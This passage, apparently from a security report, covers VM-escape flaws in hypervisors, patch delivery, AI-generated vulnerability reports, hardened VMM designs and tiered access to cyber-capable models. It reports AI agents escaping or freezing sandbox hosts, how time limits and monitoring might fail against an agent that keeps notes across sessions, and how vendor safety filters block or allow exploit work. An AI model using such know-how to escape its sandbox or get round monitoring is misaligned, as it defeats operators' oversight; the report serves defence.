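Faster rediscovery considerably strengthens the case for reporting flaws. Rescorla also worked out a case in which somebody eventually finds every flaw, so that silence only delays the harm. The calculation discounts future harm by between 3% and 12% for each year of delay. At the discovery rate fitted to the old data, a flaw takes about four years on average to be rediscovered. Reporting it is then worthwhile if secret attacks would do at least 12% to 52% as much harm as public ones, depending on the discount rate. If AI shortens the average wait to six months, the threshold falls to about 2% to 6%. Most escape flaws would presumably meet it, since a secret escape from a shared cloud server could do great harm.

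AI also makes publishing a flaw more dangerous. Rescorla assumed that attacks would begin when a flaw became public and increase as knowledge of how to exploit it spread. A model that can write the exploit in an afternoon removes most of the delay before attacks become widespread, so C_pub rises for every unpatched machine.

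## Getting fixes onto the hosts

Attackers can use a published fix as soon as they read it, but the fix protects a guest only once the guest's host is running it. The table shows the stages from the first report of a hypervisor flaw to a protected machine.

| Step | Who acts | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (is it real, and how urgent?) | Maintainers of the affected component | False alarms, duplicates, too few people |
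| Reproduction | The reporter, then the maintainers | Flaws that depend on timing or rare hardware |
| Patch | A maintainer or the reporter | Finding a fix that covers every variant |
| Review and merge | Other developers of the same component | Few qualified reviewers, risk of breaking something |
| Upstream release | The project's release managers | A fixed release schedule |
| Backport | Stable-branch maintainers and distributors | Older code that differs, fixes without a security label |
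| Distribution package | The distributor | Building and testing for many versions |
| Host update | Whoever runs the host | Compatibility tests, internal approval |
| Switching to the new code | Whoever runs the host | Guests that cannot stop |

A guest's owner can't take the last three steps, because updating the guest replaces only its own kernel and programs, and the flaw is in the host's kernel or in a VMM process on the host. The owner usually can't see which versions the host runs, either. Patching the guest still makes it harder for an intruder to gain root there, but it does nothing against an attack from another customer's guest.

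### From report to merged fix

Under QEMU's *Security Process*, a reporter files a confidential issue in the project's bug tracker. A maintainer, or an AI agent that the project runs, checks whether the flaw crosses a boundary that QEMU is meant to defend. If it doesn't, the maintainer makes the issue public and treats it as an ordinary bug. If it does, the maintainers prepare a patch in private and obtain a CVE number. They then post the patch to a public mailing list for review and make the issue public at the same time, so anyone can read about the flaw before the patch is merged or released. The maintainers handle reports as their time allows and promise no response time.

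Kernel developers ask for an exact version number and a test program with every report. According to the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* document, a bug that nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and so is not a security bug. This rule filters out reports of imaginary flaws, but it could also delay fixes for real flaws that depend on a race condition, as several of the KVM flaws do.

If a flaw is still secret, the developers may withhold a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, to allow for testing and large rollouts. The kernel's security team makes no announcements. Its role ends once a fix enters the main kernel, which Linus Torvalds maintains, according to senior kernel developer Greg KH (2026).

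Distributors share a private mailing list, linux-distros, where they can prepare updates before a flaw becomes public. The kernel team tells reporters not to write to the list until maintainers have accepted a fix, so distributors get an early warning only if the reporter decides to give one. The warnings are short. According to Openwall's records for the list, a group of AppArmor flaws stayed private for just over 14 days in early 2026, and a flaw in OpenStack, software for running a private cloud, for just under 12.

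### Backports and fixes without a label

Distributors rarely move a released system to the newest version of a program. Debian's package tracker shows four generations of *qemu* in use at once, from 5.2 in the oldest release to 11.1 in the newest. A fix written for the newest code may not fit the others, so somebody has to adapt and test it for each one.

Distributors prioritise because there are so many fixes. Debian's *CVE-2026-16288* records a QEMU flaw that upstream developers had fixed and that Debian's development releases no longer contained. The two supported releases it lists, Debian 12 and 13, were still vulnerable. Debian had marked the flaw as minor for Debian 13, which means it does not get a separate security update. A newer release can also lack a fix that an older one has. At one point Debian's *Information on source package qemu* listed a flaw in the virtual disk as fixed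 in Debian 13 but still present in the testing version of the next release.

A fix that nobody has labelled as a security fix may not enter this queue at all. Trail of Bits' agent twice used flaws whose fixes lacked that label. In *docs*, a July 2026 proposal, Berrangé listed types of bug that QEMU's developers would fix as routine work, without a security label. They include bugs that let a guest make QEMU use unlimited host memory, and a flaw that lets an inner guest with an assigned physical device affect the QEMU process on the real host. Another developer, Michael S. Tsirkin, objected that unlimited memory use "really is a bug we need to fix". When Tsirkin's own computer ran out of memory, Linux killed the web browser instead of the virtual machine about half the time.

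Labels also become less useful when there are too many of them, as happened with Copy Fail, a flaw that lets an ordinary Linux account become root. It isn't an escape flaw, but kernel fixes for KVM reach hosts the same way. Red Hat's *Beyond automation* recounts that the kernel project published the flaw's CVE record on 22 April 2026 along with 99 others, and that the description mentioned only the removal of unnecessary complexity. Distributors had a week to act on the record but didn't recognise its importance. On 29 April a security company published a working attack. Red Hat learned of the attack that day, with everyone else, and shipped its first update five days later.

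The record did have a severity score, but the score didn't stand out. In a later mailing-list exchange, Solar Designer, who works on security for Linux distributions, counted 168 flaws that the kernel team had scored on a single Saturday. Copy Fail got 7.8, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. Greg KH (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, replied that the scores should be the signal and that the only way to get every fix is to run the latest release, and refused a request to warn distributors about the most serious flaws. The team's agreement with governments forbids advance notice to anyone, because the team would then have to notify everyone.

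Running the latest release would solve the labelling problem, because an operator who takes every fix doesn't need to know which ones matter. But each new kernel also brings unrelated changes that might break something. Red Hat calls "patch everything" a broken model and recommends judging which flaws threaten a particular system. Red Hat sells help with that judgement, but its customers do have trouble with frequent updates. Still, its advice works only if people recognise the dangerous flaws, and the distributors missed Copy Fail for a week.

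Attackers can also learn from a public fix which function was wrong, so the kernel developer Willy Tarreau leaves unneeded details out of the descriptions attached to fixes. Yves-Alexis Perez, who has to pick out such fixes for downstream users, complained in the discussion thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that this hides the fixes from defenders too. Perez seems to have the better argument, because a language model can study the changed code without a description, and an attacker needs only one useful fix, while a distributor needs to find them all. In reply, Greg KH pointed to a European law that will require projects to report their security fixes from the end of 2027. Distributors could then work from those reports.

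### Packages, reboots and running guests

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now issues regular kernel updates every four weeks and critical fixes every two, replacing a three-week cycle, according to ITPro's *Ubuntu shifts to four-week update cycle*. It started a cycle early for Copy Fail, on 3 May, according to its *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). In *Beyond Mythos*, Canonical says it aims to release the updates it considers most vital within 24 hours on average. The security company Depthfirst told Cybernews that a container-escape flaw in the kernel, which it had revealed in August, was still unpatched in the latest Ubuntu.

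Installing a package replaces files on the host's disk, but a QEMU process that started before the update keeps running the old code. Restarting the guest from inside usually doesn't help, because QEMU resets the virtual hardware without ending its own process. The operator has to shut the virtual machine down completely and start it again, or move it to a new QEMU process.

Live migration moves a guest to a new process without shutting the guest down. The old process copies the guest's memory to the new one while the guest keeps working, then pauses it briefly to transfer what has changed and hands over control. This requires spare capacity and, if the guest moves to another machine, a compatible processor. A guest with direct control of a physical device, such as a graphics card, is much harder to move.

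Fixing a flaw in KVM or the host's network code normally requires rebooting the whole host, so the operator must first migrate or stop every guest on it. Live patching can avoid this by replacing the faulty functions in the running kernel. But the vendor must prepare each live patch for a specific kernel. The live patch in Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:19572* (2026), which fixes a flaw called Dirty Frag, fits only one kernel build. Kernel live patching also can't fix flaws in QEMU, which is an ordinary program that runs outside the kernel.

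### New rules for AI-generated reports

More reports slow down every early step. Red Hat assessed about 21 vulnerabilities a day in 2025 and 24 a day in the first four months of 2026. The rate roughly doubled to 47 a day in the first half of May, though two weeks are too short to establish a trend.

Many reports are duplicates. Greg KH wrote in April that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days needed to merge a fix. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Torvalds as calling the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described a similar flood of reports at OpenStack and considered ending secrecy for any flaw found with a language model. The next day Stanley added that the project's processes were "bursting at the seams", even though OpenStack never keeps a flaw secret for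 more than 90 days.

Other reports exaggerate real bugs. Most of what reaches the kernel's security team turns out to be ordinary bugs. Models can also report crashes that no attacker could cause. While testing the compression library zlib, GPT-5.5-Cyber triggered a crash that required the calling program to behave in an extremely unlikely way. It set the crash aside and kept looking, but weaker models tend to report such crashes, according to Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*. A maintainer may spend hours disproving a false report. The curl project left the bounty platform HackerOne and later returned, which Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* connects with the strain on small teams.

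The kernel developers moved quickly to treat AI-detected flaws as public. Torvalds suggested this on 6 May (quoted in Peisach, 2026, *Documentation*), and the documentation's maintainer had accepted a set of new rules by 12 May (Tarreau, 2026, *Documentation*). Reporters should still keep the test program private until a maintainer asks for it. The developers want short, plain-text reports that don't speculate about consequences. They also ask reporters to have the AI write a fix and to test it first, because many AI tools are "actually better at writing code than evaluating it".

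QEMU moved security reports from email to its bug tracker, where any of its component maintainers can see them. Its developers now generally refuse requests for secrecy beyond the time needed to write a patch, since they expect other people with automated tools to find the same flaws. QEMU's *Reporting a bug* requires anyone using automated tools to say so, file at most five reports a week and have no more than ten open at once. Maintainers may close a larger batch unread, even if the reports are valid. Anyone with more findings needs permission, and the developers expect them to write patches and see them through review.

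These limits protect the maintainers' time, but they could leave real flaws unreported. At five a week, someone with 100 valid findings would need 20 weeks to file them, even if maintainers closed issues fast enough to allow that pace, while an attacker with the same tools doesn't have to wait. The exception for people who bring patches makes the rule more sensible, because their reports take maintainers the least time.

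Canonical has changed less. It judges a report on its technical merit, regardless of how the reporter found the flaw, and gives no customer or partner exclusive early notice.

### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet, the programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, tries to relieve maintainers of much of this work. Work on each project starts with a conversation about what the project needs and which code has had little attention. A Trail of Bits engineer then spends a week searching the project's code with OpenAI's models. Engineers reproduce each finding, compare it with the project's account of what counts as an attack, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They also write patches and tests. Nothing reaches a maintainer without this review, and maintainers decide what to merge and how to disclose the vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

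The programme covered 19 projects in its first week. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that maintainers had merged 37 of 64 proposed code changes and fixed 19 of 51 public issues. These figures omit most of the findings reported privately. The code changes also include new tests, scanning tools and features, so not all of them repair vulnerabilities. None of the projects that Trail of Bits names for that week is a hypervisor.

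Maintainers responded at different speeds. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library for Python, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours. Another maintainer praised the reports' accuracy but said it would "take us a while to get through them all", which shows that even good reports can create a backlog. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so maintainers were probably less pleased overall than the published comments suggest.

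A later, undated tally by Trail of Bits covers 72 code bases and 2,055 issues:

| Status | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patch merged by the project | 472 | 23% |
| Patch written, not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |

Projects had accepted about 70% of the existing patches, so writing patches delayed more fixes than getting them accepted did. This is surprising for a programme with specialist engineers and frontier models, but the engineers' checks on each patch may take most of the time. In OpenAI's kernel search, the delay came after the patches were written. The system had written a patch for every flaw, but after ten days only about a tenth of the patches were in or near the main kernel. Neither set of figures shows how many machines had received a fix.

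### Whether AI-written patches can close the gap

The first argument for AI-written patches is that they take little effort to produce. A model that has traced a flaw to a missing check already has most of the information it needs to write the fix, and it can produce hundreds of fixes while a maintainer writes a few. Similar tools can help with review. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a personal blog post, reports that the kernel's networking developers use language models to review code and that a Google tool called Sashiko checks patches before people see them. Models could also help with backporting, because adapting a known fix to older code is a narrow task with a clear test. The older program should stop failing and otherwise behave as before.

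The first problem is patch quality. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* describes one maintainer's experiment that produced 60 AI patches, about two thirds of which were correct after cleanup. Someone still has to identify the other 20 or so. Merging hundreds of hypervisor patches in a hurry could also add new flaws, as earlier changes to working code did in KVM and QEMU.

Stanley worries that companies train public language models on what users type, so a maintainer who asks for help with a secret flaw might reveal it to others. A model running on the project's own computers would avoid this. QEMU's policy, however, has been to refuse all AI-generated code. *QEMU may allow AI-generated contributions in non-critical areas* reported that the project might relax this ban, but a fix to a virtual device that guests can attack would probably not count as non-critical.

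The strongest reply is that writing the patch is often a small part of the wait. Calif's QEMU flaw gives a rough idea of the delays. The developers received the report 147 days before the fix became public, and two Ubuntu releases were still vulnerable 169 days after that. If AI had produced the patch on the first day, it could have removed nearly all of the first period, when few people knew of the flaw, but it would not by itself have shortened the second, when anyone could read the fix. AI could also shorten the second period by preparing and testing backports, but distributors would still have to release them and operators would still have to restart the virtual machines.

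AI-written patches seem likely to help most with the thousands of confirmed flaws that have no patch. They help less with flaws whose fixes are already public, which are the ones attackers can find most easily.

### Cloud operators and organisations with their own hosts

A large cloud operator can sometimes protect its hosts before a flaw becomes public, either because it found the flaw itself or because a researcher or another company warned it. Amazon's employees reported the March flaw in KVM's shadow MMU, so Amazon could have started fixing its own servers before other operators knew about it. Vercel warned other makers of sandboxes about PwnEscape. Under the kernel's rules, an "affected party" can ask for a short delay before publication, and a large rollout is one of the few accepted reasons.

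These early warnings may become rarer. The kernel's security team gives none, QEMU refuses most requests for secrecy, and kernel developers treat flaws found with AI as public from the start. Large operators can still build a patched kernel without waiting for a distributor, try it on a few servers, and move guests off each host before rebooting it. Their own searches for flaws become more valuable if they get less advance notice.

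An organisation that runs its own hosts usually waits for a distributor's package and then fits the update around its other systems. Red Hat received more than 1,300 support requests about Copy Fail. Some customers had applications that tend to break after updates, and others had to negotiate with internal teams that would accept no downtime. One ran a version of OpenStack tied to an older Red Hat release and didn't know where to get the patched packages. Better upstream fixes would not have solved any of these problems.

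Such an organisation has an advantage over a public cloud because it doesn't rent guests to strangers, but it loses that advantage if its guests run untrusted code or AI agents. Where they do, the organisation needs spare capacity to migrate guests and a routine for rebooting the hosts at short notice. It can also switch off features such as nested virtualization where nobody uses them, which puts some flaws out of attackers' reach before anyone has found them.

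## Which designs leave a guest less to attack

Operators can defend against flaws that nobody has found yet by switching off unused features, choosing a VMM with fewer devices, restricting the VMM process, or using a hypervisor whose developers have proved parts of it correct. These defences matter more now that a model can turn a published fix into an exploit within hours, because they also protect hosts that haven't installed the fix.

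### QEMU and Firecracker compared

QEMU is written mostly in C and can emulate dozens of devices, including sound cards, graphics cards and USB controllers. AWS wrote Firecracker in Rust and released it in 2018 with four devices: a network card, a disk, a serial console, and a keyboard controller used only to shut the guest down. AWS has since added a few more, such as a channel for exchanging data with the host and a random-number device.

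A QEMU guest can attack only the devices its operator has given it, so an operator can leave it less to attack by including fewer devices. In the Trail of Bits test, Artem Dinaburg tried to build QEMU with only the features the guest needed. The build still contained VAPIC, which a Debian guest apparently never needs and which the agent used in its escape. It is hard to remove every unneeded feature from a large program without knowing everything in it.

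Firecracker also comes with a program called the jailer, which starts as root. The jailer prepares a directory containing only the files the virtual machine needs and makes it Firecracker's entire file system. It can also hide the host's other processes from Firecracker and limit its memory use. The jailer then switches to an unprivileged account and starts Firecracker, which installs a system call filter before running the guest.

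The host kernel checks every system call against this filter and can refuse the call or kill the thread that made it. According to the documentation of Linx, a library for building such filters, a process can tighten its filter but never remove it, so it cannot use a forbidden call to reach a kernel flaw. Firecracker uses a filter by default. QEMU has one too, but it is off by default.

The table shows how each measure affects the four main outcomes of an attack.

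| Measure | Crash | Leak of host memory | Code running in the VMM process | Control of the host kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer virtual devices | Fewer ways to cause one | Fewer ways to cause one | Fewer ways to achieve it | Little effect, unless the host kernel emulates the device |
| Rust instead of C | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents most leaks from the VMM | Prevents most cases | No effect on flaws in the kernel |
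| Jailer | Can stop a guest from using up host memory, but not a VMM crash | Protects other files, but not the VMM's own memory | Doesn't prevent it | Harder from the VMM process, no effect on direct attacks |
| System call filter | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Blocks kernel flaws behind forbidden calls |
| No nested virtualization | Prevents crashes through KVM's nested code | Prevents leaks through that code | No effect | Prevents attacks through that code |

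Firecracker's design mainly protects the VMM process and limits what an attacker can do from inside it. It does much less to protect KVM and the host's network code, which handle the guest's requests directly. This fits Trail of Bits' Firecracker run, in which the agent froze the host through kernel flaws but did not escape.

### Optional features and shared code

The flaws of 2026 offer a rough test of how much an operator gains by removing features.

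| Flaw | What the guest needed | Could the operator do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Januscape and Zapscape | Nested virtualization | Usually |
| CVE-2026-5747 in Firecracker | The PCI transport | Yes, it is off by default |
| Calif's QEMU escape | A virtual graphics card and the remote display server | Yes, on most servers |
| The libslirp flaws | Networking through libslirp | Yes, by using a TAP device |
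| VAPIC in QEMU | A feature for old versions of Windows | Probably |
| ITScape | An emulated ARM interrupt component | Rarely, because most VMMs create it automatically |
| PwnEscape | A virtio network card | No, if the guest needs a network |

Most of these attacks needed something that many operators could have left out. Operators who removed all of it would still have been exposed to PwnEscape and, on ARM, to ITScape. Both affect the host kernel directly, so they are among the most dangerous flaws in the table.

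A small virtual machine can also rely on a badly confined helper program on the host. Kata Containers, a project that runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, uses such a program to share files with the guest. The program had a path traversal flaw, which means a file name could lead it outside the directory it should stay in. In one configuration, Kata ran the program as root with its sandbox and system call filter switched off, so an attacker with root in the guest could become root on the host, according to *CVE-2026-47243* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Memory-safe languages don't prevent this kind of mistake, but confinement would have limited the damage.

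### The urunc test

ITScape also provided a test of system call filters. The vulnerable component, the ITS, is part of KVM's emulated interrupt controller. *When the bug is real but the path isn't* (Nanos, 2026) describes reproducing the attack on a physical ARM board with the kernel's address randomisation switched off. Hyunwoo Kim's public demonstration had used an emulated processor.

Nanos then checked which VMMs create the ITS. QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Dragonball and recent versions of Firecracker all did. The exception was urunc, a container runtime that runs each application in a small virtual machine as a unikernel (a program combined with only the operating system code it needs). Its system call filter stopped the VMM from creating the ITS. When Nanos removed the filter, the guest could reach the ITS, which is good evidence that the filter was the cause.

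This result is unusual because a system call filter on the VMM normally doesn't protect against flaws in KVM. A guest reaches KVM through VM exits, which don't pass through the filter. But the VMM has to make a system call to create the ITS, so a filter that blocks that call leaves the guest with no ITS to attack.

urunc's own documentation confirms only part of this account. Nubificus' *Seccomp in Urunc*, which is older than ITScape, describes the filters but no rule against creating devices. With Firecracker, urunc relies on Firecracker's built-in filter, and with QEMU it turns on QEMU's own filtering options. Both VMMs create the ITS in normal use, so their filters presumably allow it. urunc supplies its own filter only for Solo5-hvt, a very small VMM for unikernels. The protection that Nanos observed therefore probably applies to Solo5-hvt and not to urunc in general.

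The protection is also easy to lose. According to Nubificus, a single command-line option turns off the filters for every VMM but one. Nanos contrasts this with Firecracker 1.12.1 and earlier, which contain no code for the ITS. Version 1.13.0 added it because the new PCI transport required it, and Firecracker now creates it even for guests that don't use PCI. Nanos found no mention of this in the project's changelog. An operator who left PCI off avoided CVE-2026-5747, but on ARM the same upgrade exposed them to ITScape. Even with a small VMM, the operator has to check what each new version adds.

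### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that only make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier. They expect the tedious kind to lose much of its value, because a model can do many dull steps quickly and cheaply. One way to tell them apart is that an attacker who already has a flaw can get past a tedious defence with more work, but needs another flaw or a configuration mistake to get past a hard barrier.

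OpenAI's kernel search suggests that some hardening mostly slows attackers rather than stopping them, since exploits for Google's hardened kernel cost only a little more than those for an ordinary desktop system. But in the Trail of Bits test, AppArmor's limits on file access and the lack of a display each prevented the agent from exploiting a flaw it had found, and it moved on to others.

Randomising memory addresses can stop an attacker who has no way to read host memory, but a small leak may reveal the layout, as in PwnEscape. Models can also get through barriers. Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

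Several barriers are still much better than one, provided they fail independently. If an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting through each of three independent layers, the chance of getting through all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. But a flaw in KVM or the host's network code can give the attacker control of the host kernel, which enforces both the jailer and the system call filter. The chance of a full escape is then closer to the chance of finding that one flaw.

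Trail of Bits also recommends that people who run AI agents use logging, active monitoring, a time limit and a fresh environment for each use. A time limit slows an attack without ruling it out, but it could have stopped the zero-day escape, which took about 12 hours. It would help less if the agent could save its notes and continue in the next session. Monitoring seems more promising because failed attempts often froze the host.

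### Hypervisors with mathematical proofs

Formal verification is the most ambitious way to build a barrier. Developers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input, whereas testing and fuzzing can cover only some inputs. A computer checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel that leaves drivers and most other services to separate programs) that can also act as a hypervisor. Its proofs cover the C code and, on some processors, the compiled machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler on those processors. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports that the proofs for 64-bit ARM now also cover confidentiality, which means an application cannot learn information it has no permission to see, if the proofs' assumptions hold.

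seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those assumptions. The project takes about 340 lines of ARM assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code to be correct, along with the hardware and the management of its caches. It also assumes that no device misuses its direct access to memory. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. Virtual devices run in separate programs outside the kernel, so a flaw in one of them can still give an attacker control of that program.

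AWS has brought formal verification to a commercial cloud. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers split the company's hypervisor in two. The larger part still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines, but it can now access their memory only through the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust program that checks every request.

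The confidentiality proof compares two versions of the machine that look identical to an observer but contain different private data. They must still look identical after any operation. If a guest's secret could affect something the observer sees, the two versions would look different and the proof would fail. AWS has also proved that the verified operations follow their specification, always finish, and never corrupt memory.

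The verification covers less than early descriptions suggested. Mulligan (2025) wrote in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS had proved correct behaviour "for all operations". Saidi later wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covers only the core calls that start, run and stop a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues also include power management and some fault handling, but list PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller as future work. The interrupt controller's omission matters because ITScape was in KVM's virtual interrupt controller.

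The AWS proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. For side channels, it relies on a rule instead of a proof. Customers' instances never share a processor core's closest caches, according to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*.

Google's pKVM makes a similar split on Android phones. According to Android's security documentation, its core has roughly 10,000 lines of code, compared with 20 million for Linux, and keeps a protected guest's memory private even if an attacker controls the Android kernel. The attacker could still refuse to run the guests. The VMM and its virtual devices remain in the Android host, outside the core.

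pKVM doesn't have a complete proof. Memarian, Simner and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Android Shell*, tried a cheaper method: they wrote a specification in ordinary C and compared it with pKVM's behaviour during tests. They found five bugs, four of them while reading the code closely enough to write the specification. The work took about one person-year, while pKVM itself had taken about 30. It left out access to physical devices and the interrupt controller.

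pKVM has also earned SESIP Level 5, a demanding security certification, according to Google's *Android’s pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software*. Certification is weaker than proof, however. In March 2026, stack.watch's *Android pkvm Init Memory Corruption* (2026) listed a logic error in the code that sets up a virtual machine, which could corrupt memory and let a local attacker gain privileges.

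### What operators give up

Someone who only wants to contain an AI agent gives up little by choosing a small design, because the agent rarely needs a virtual display, a USB controller or its own virtual machines. A cloud provider has a harder choice, because some customers pay for nested virtualization and others want to run desktop systems that Firecracker can't display.

Leaving a guest less to attack can also reduce performance. AWS warns that going back from PCI to Firecracker's older transport may reduce throughput and increase delays. Avoiding vhost slows networking. A system call filter can break the program it protects if it forbids a call the program needs. Nubificus tested its Solo5-hvt filter on only two Ubuntu releases and advises users to test it first on any other system.

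The main drawback of proofs is the labour they require. AWS's models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines, and its engineers had to avoid some of Rust's more advanced features to make the code easier to reason about. They also have to maintain the proofs as they add features. AWS leaves the isolation engine on for every customer of its newest ARM servers, so the loss of speed is presumably acceptable.

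Automation is reducing the labour of writing security proofs. An earlier team wrote 4,800 lines of proof by hand to show confidentiality for a version of KVM with a small protected core. *Highly Automated Verification of Security Properties for Unmodified System Software* (Yang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that verified four existing code bases, including a version of that hypervisor. The paper reports replacing thousands of lines of security proofs with fewer than 200 lines of definitions. Users still have to trust parts of the tool and state the right security properties.

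AI agents may further reduce the effort verification takes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel. Their method covers address translation and devices with direct memory access, both of which seL4's proofs largely assume work correctly. xv6 is far simpler than a production hypervisor, but the same approach could make it practical to verify interrupt controllers and virtual devices. People would still have to check that each specification describes the behaviour they want. Memarian and colleagues found nine errors in their own pKVM specification through random testing.

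## Who should have access to models that can find escapes

An operator can choose a safer design without permission, but testing that design with a frontier model requires permission from the company that runs the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both let vetted defenders do more with their models than the public can, but they differ on whom they admit and what they still block.

### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

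Suppose a maintainer learns that a guest can write outside a buffer in QEMU. The flaw might only crash the guest's own virtual machine, or it might let the guest take over the host. The surest way to find out is to try to build the exploit, but an attacker would ask a model to do the same thing, and can use exactly the same words. The two cases differ in who owns the host, whether the owner agreed to the test and what happens to the exploit afterwards, none of which is visible in the task.

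OpenAI's definition of cyber abuse covers dual-use work that someone does maliciously, without proper authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. But an attacker can claim to be authorised just as a legitimate user can.

Code ownership is a poor test of who should be allowed to use a model to look for flaws in hypervisors. Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to look for flaws in source code they own, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). But QEMU, KVM and Firecracker are open source, so an attacker's copy looks the same as a cloud provider's.

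Many flaws can be fixed without an exploit, which narrows the problem of access. A missing bounds check needs repair whether or not anyone can exploit it, and a program that triggers the flaw is usually enough to confirm it. Defenders need exploits mainly to decide what to fix first and to test whether confinement holds. For example, Debian's staff postponed a libslirp fix because the flaw only allowed reading, and an agent then combined that flaw with another to escape. A company can still let many people search for flaws and far fewer build exploits, and both companies roughly do this.

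### Anthropic's three tiers

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A separate scheme gave vetted security teams fewer restrictions on less capable models. In October, Anthropic announced that it was merging the two into one programme with three tiers (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). People outside the programme can use general models such as Claude Opus 5.5, whose filters block most security work.

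The table combines the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* with test results reported by Help Net Security. In the test, Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated multistage attacks five times each under the filters for different tiers.

| Access | Work allowed | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Outcome of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Code review, patching known flaws | No application | None | All blocked at the first prompt |
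| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days | 46 blocked, 4 successful |
| Red Team | Exploit development, authorised attacks | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | None blocked, 34 successful |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None | Not reported |

The test consists of attacks that Defense Access isn't meant to support, so the 46 blocked attempts don't mean that it fails defenders. The results do show how much the filters matter, because the same model completed about two thirds of the attacks without them.

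Research on VM escapes spans two of Anthropic's access tiers. Defense Access covers confirming a flaw, and Red Team Access covers writing the exploit. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks in every tier, but escape attempts often crash the host before one works, so a filter might flag a legitimate test as a prohibited attack. Anthropic warns that even approved users may have permitted work blocked.

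A testing firm must show evidence such as a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation to join the Red Team tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access. Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse.

### OpenAI's programmes and the GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI began vetting security users in February under a scheme it announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's attempt to make these tools widely available with Anthropic's much smaller release of Mythos Preview.

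Models still often refused defenders' requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI therefore divided Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

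Blue makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, because Sol itself is trained to refuse them. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, Blue raised Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. A defender with Blue may therefore find an escape flaw but struggle to get an exploit for it, although pwn.ai's team did use Sol in its work on PwnEscape. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI lets approved individuals use its more permissive tier.

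GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is the first of these specialised models that OpenAI has rated "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety framework. International Business Times Australia reported that OpenAI offered it first to selected Red customers, including Mozilla and Cisco, and planned to admit the rest within weeks. By default, the model accepts programmatic requests only from approved networks.

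The US government has influenced general releases too. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this the normal procedure because such limits keep the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to object, since it loses sales during the delay, but the objection has some merit for hypervisors because many companies outside the group run their own hosts.

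OpenAI uses several layers of filtering for the wider public. The model refuses some requests. Separate classifiers check its output as it writes, and can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Suspicious activity can also trigger a review of the account's other conversations. This account review suits the dual-use problem best, because a user's behaviour over weeks reveals more about their purpose than a single request for an exploit.

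### The argument for a head start

Both companies justify restricted access by arguing that defenders need time to prepare. The argument has three premises:

1. The people who can fix important software get a capable model before attackers do.
2. They use the interval to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes.
3. Attackers can't get a comparable model in the meantime.

If any of these is false, the restriction loses much of its benefit while still keeping some defenders out.

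Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but think attackers could benefit first if AI companies release the models carelessly. They compare the models to fuzzers, which did help attackers, as people had feared, but which defenders now depend on.

Giving everyone access to a model that can find escapes helps unskilled attackers much more than public fuzzers did, because the model can both find a crash and turn it into an exploit. A fuzzer only finds the crash, and attackers needed considerable skill to do the rest. Still, defenders benefited from fuzzers that anyone could use, which partly undermines the case for restricting models.

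### Defenders inside and outside the programmes

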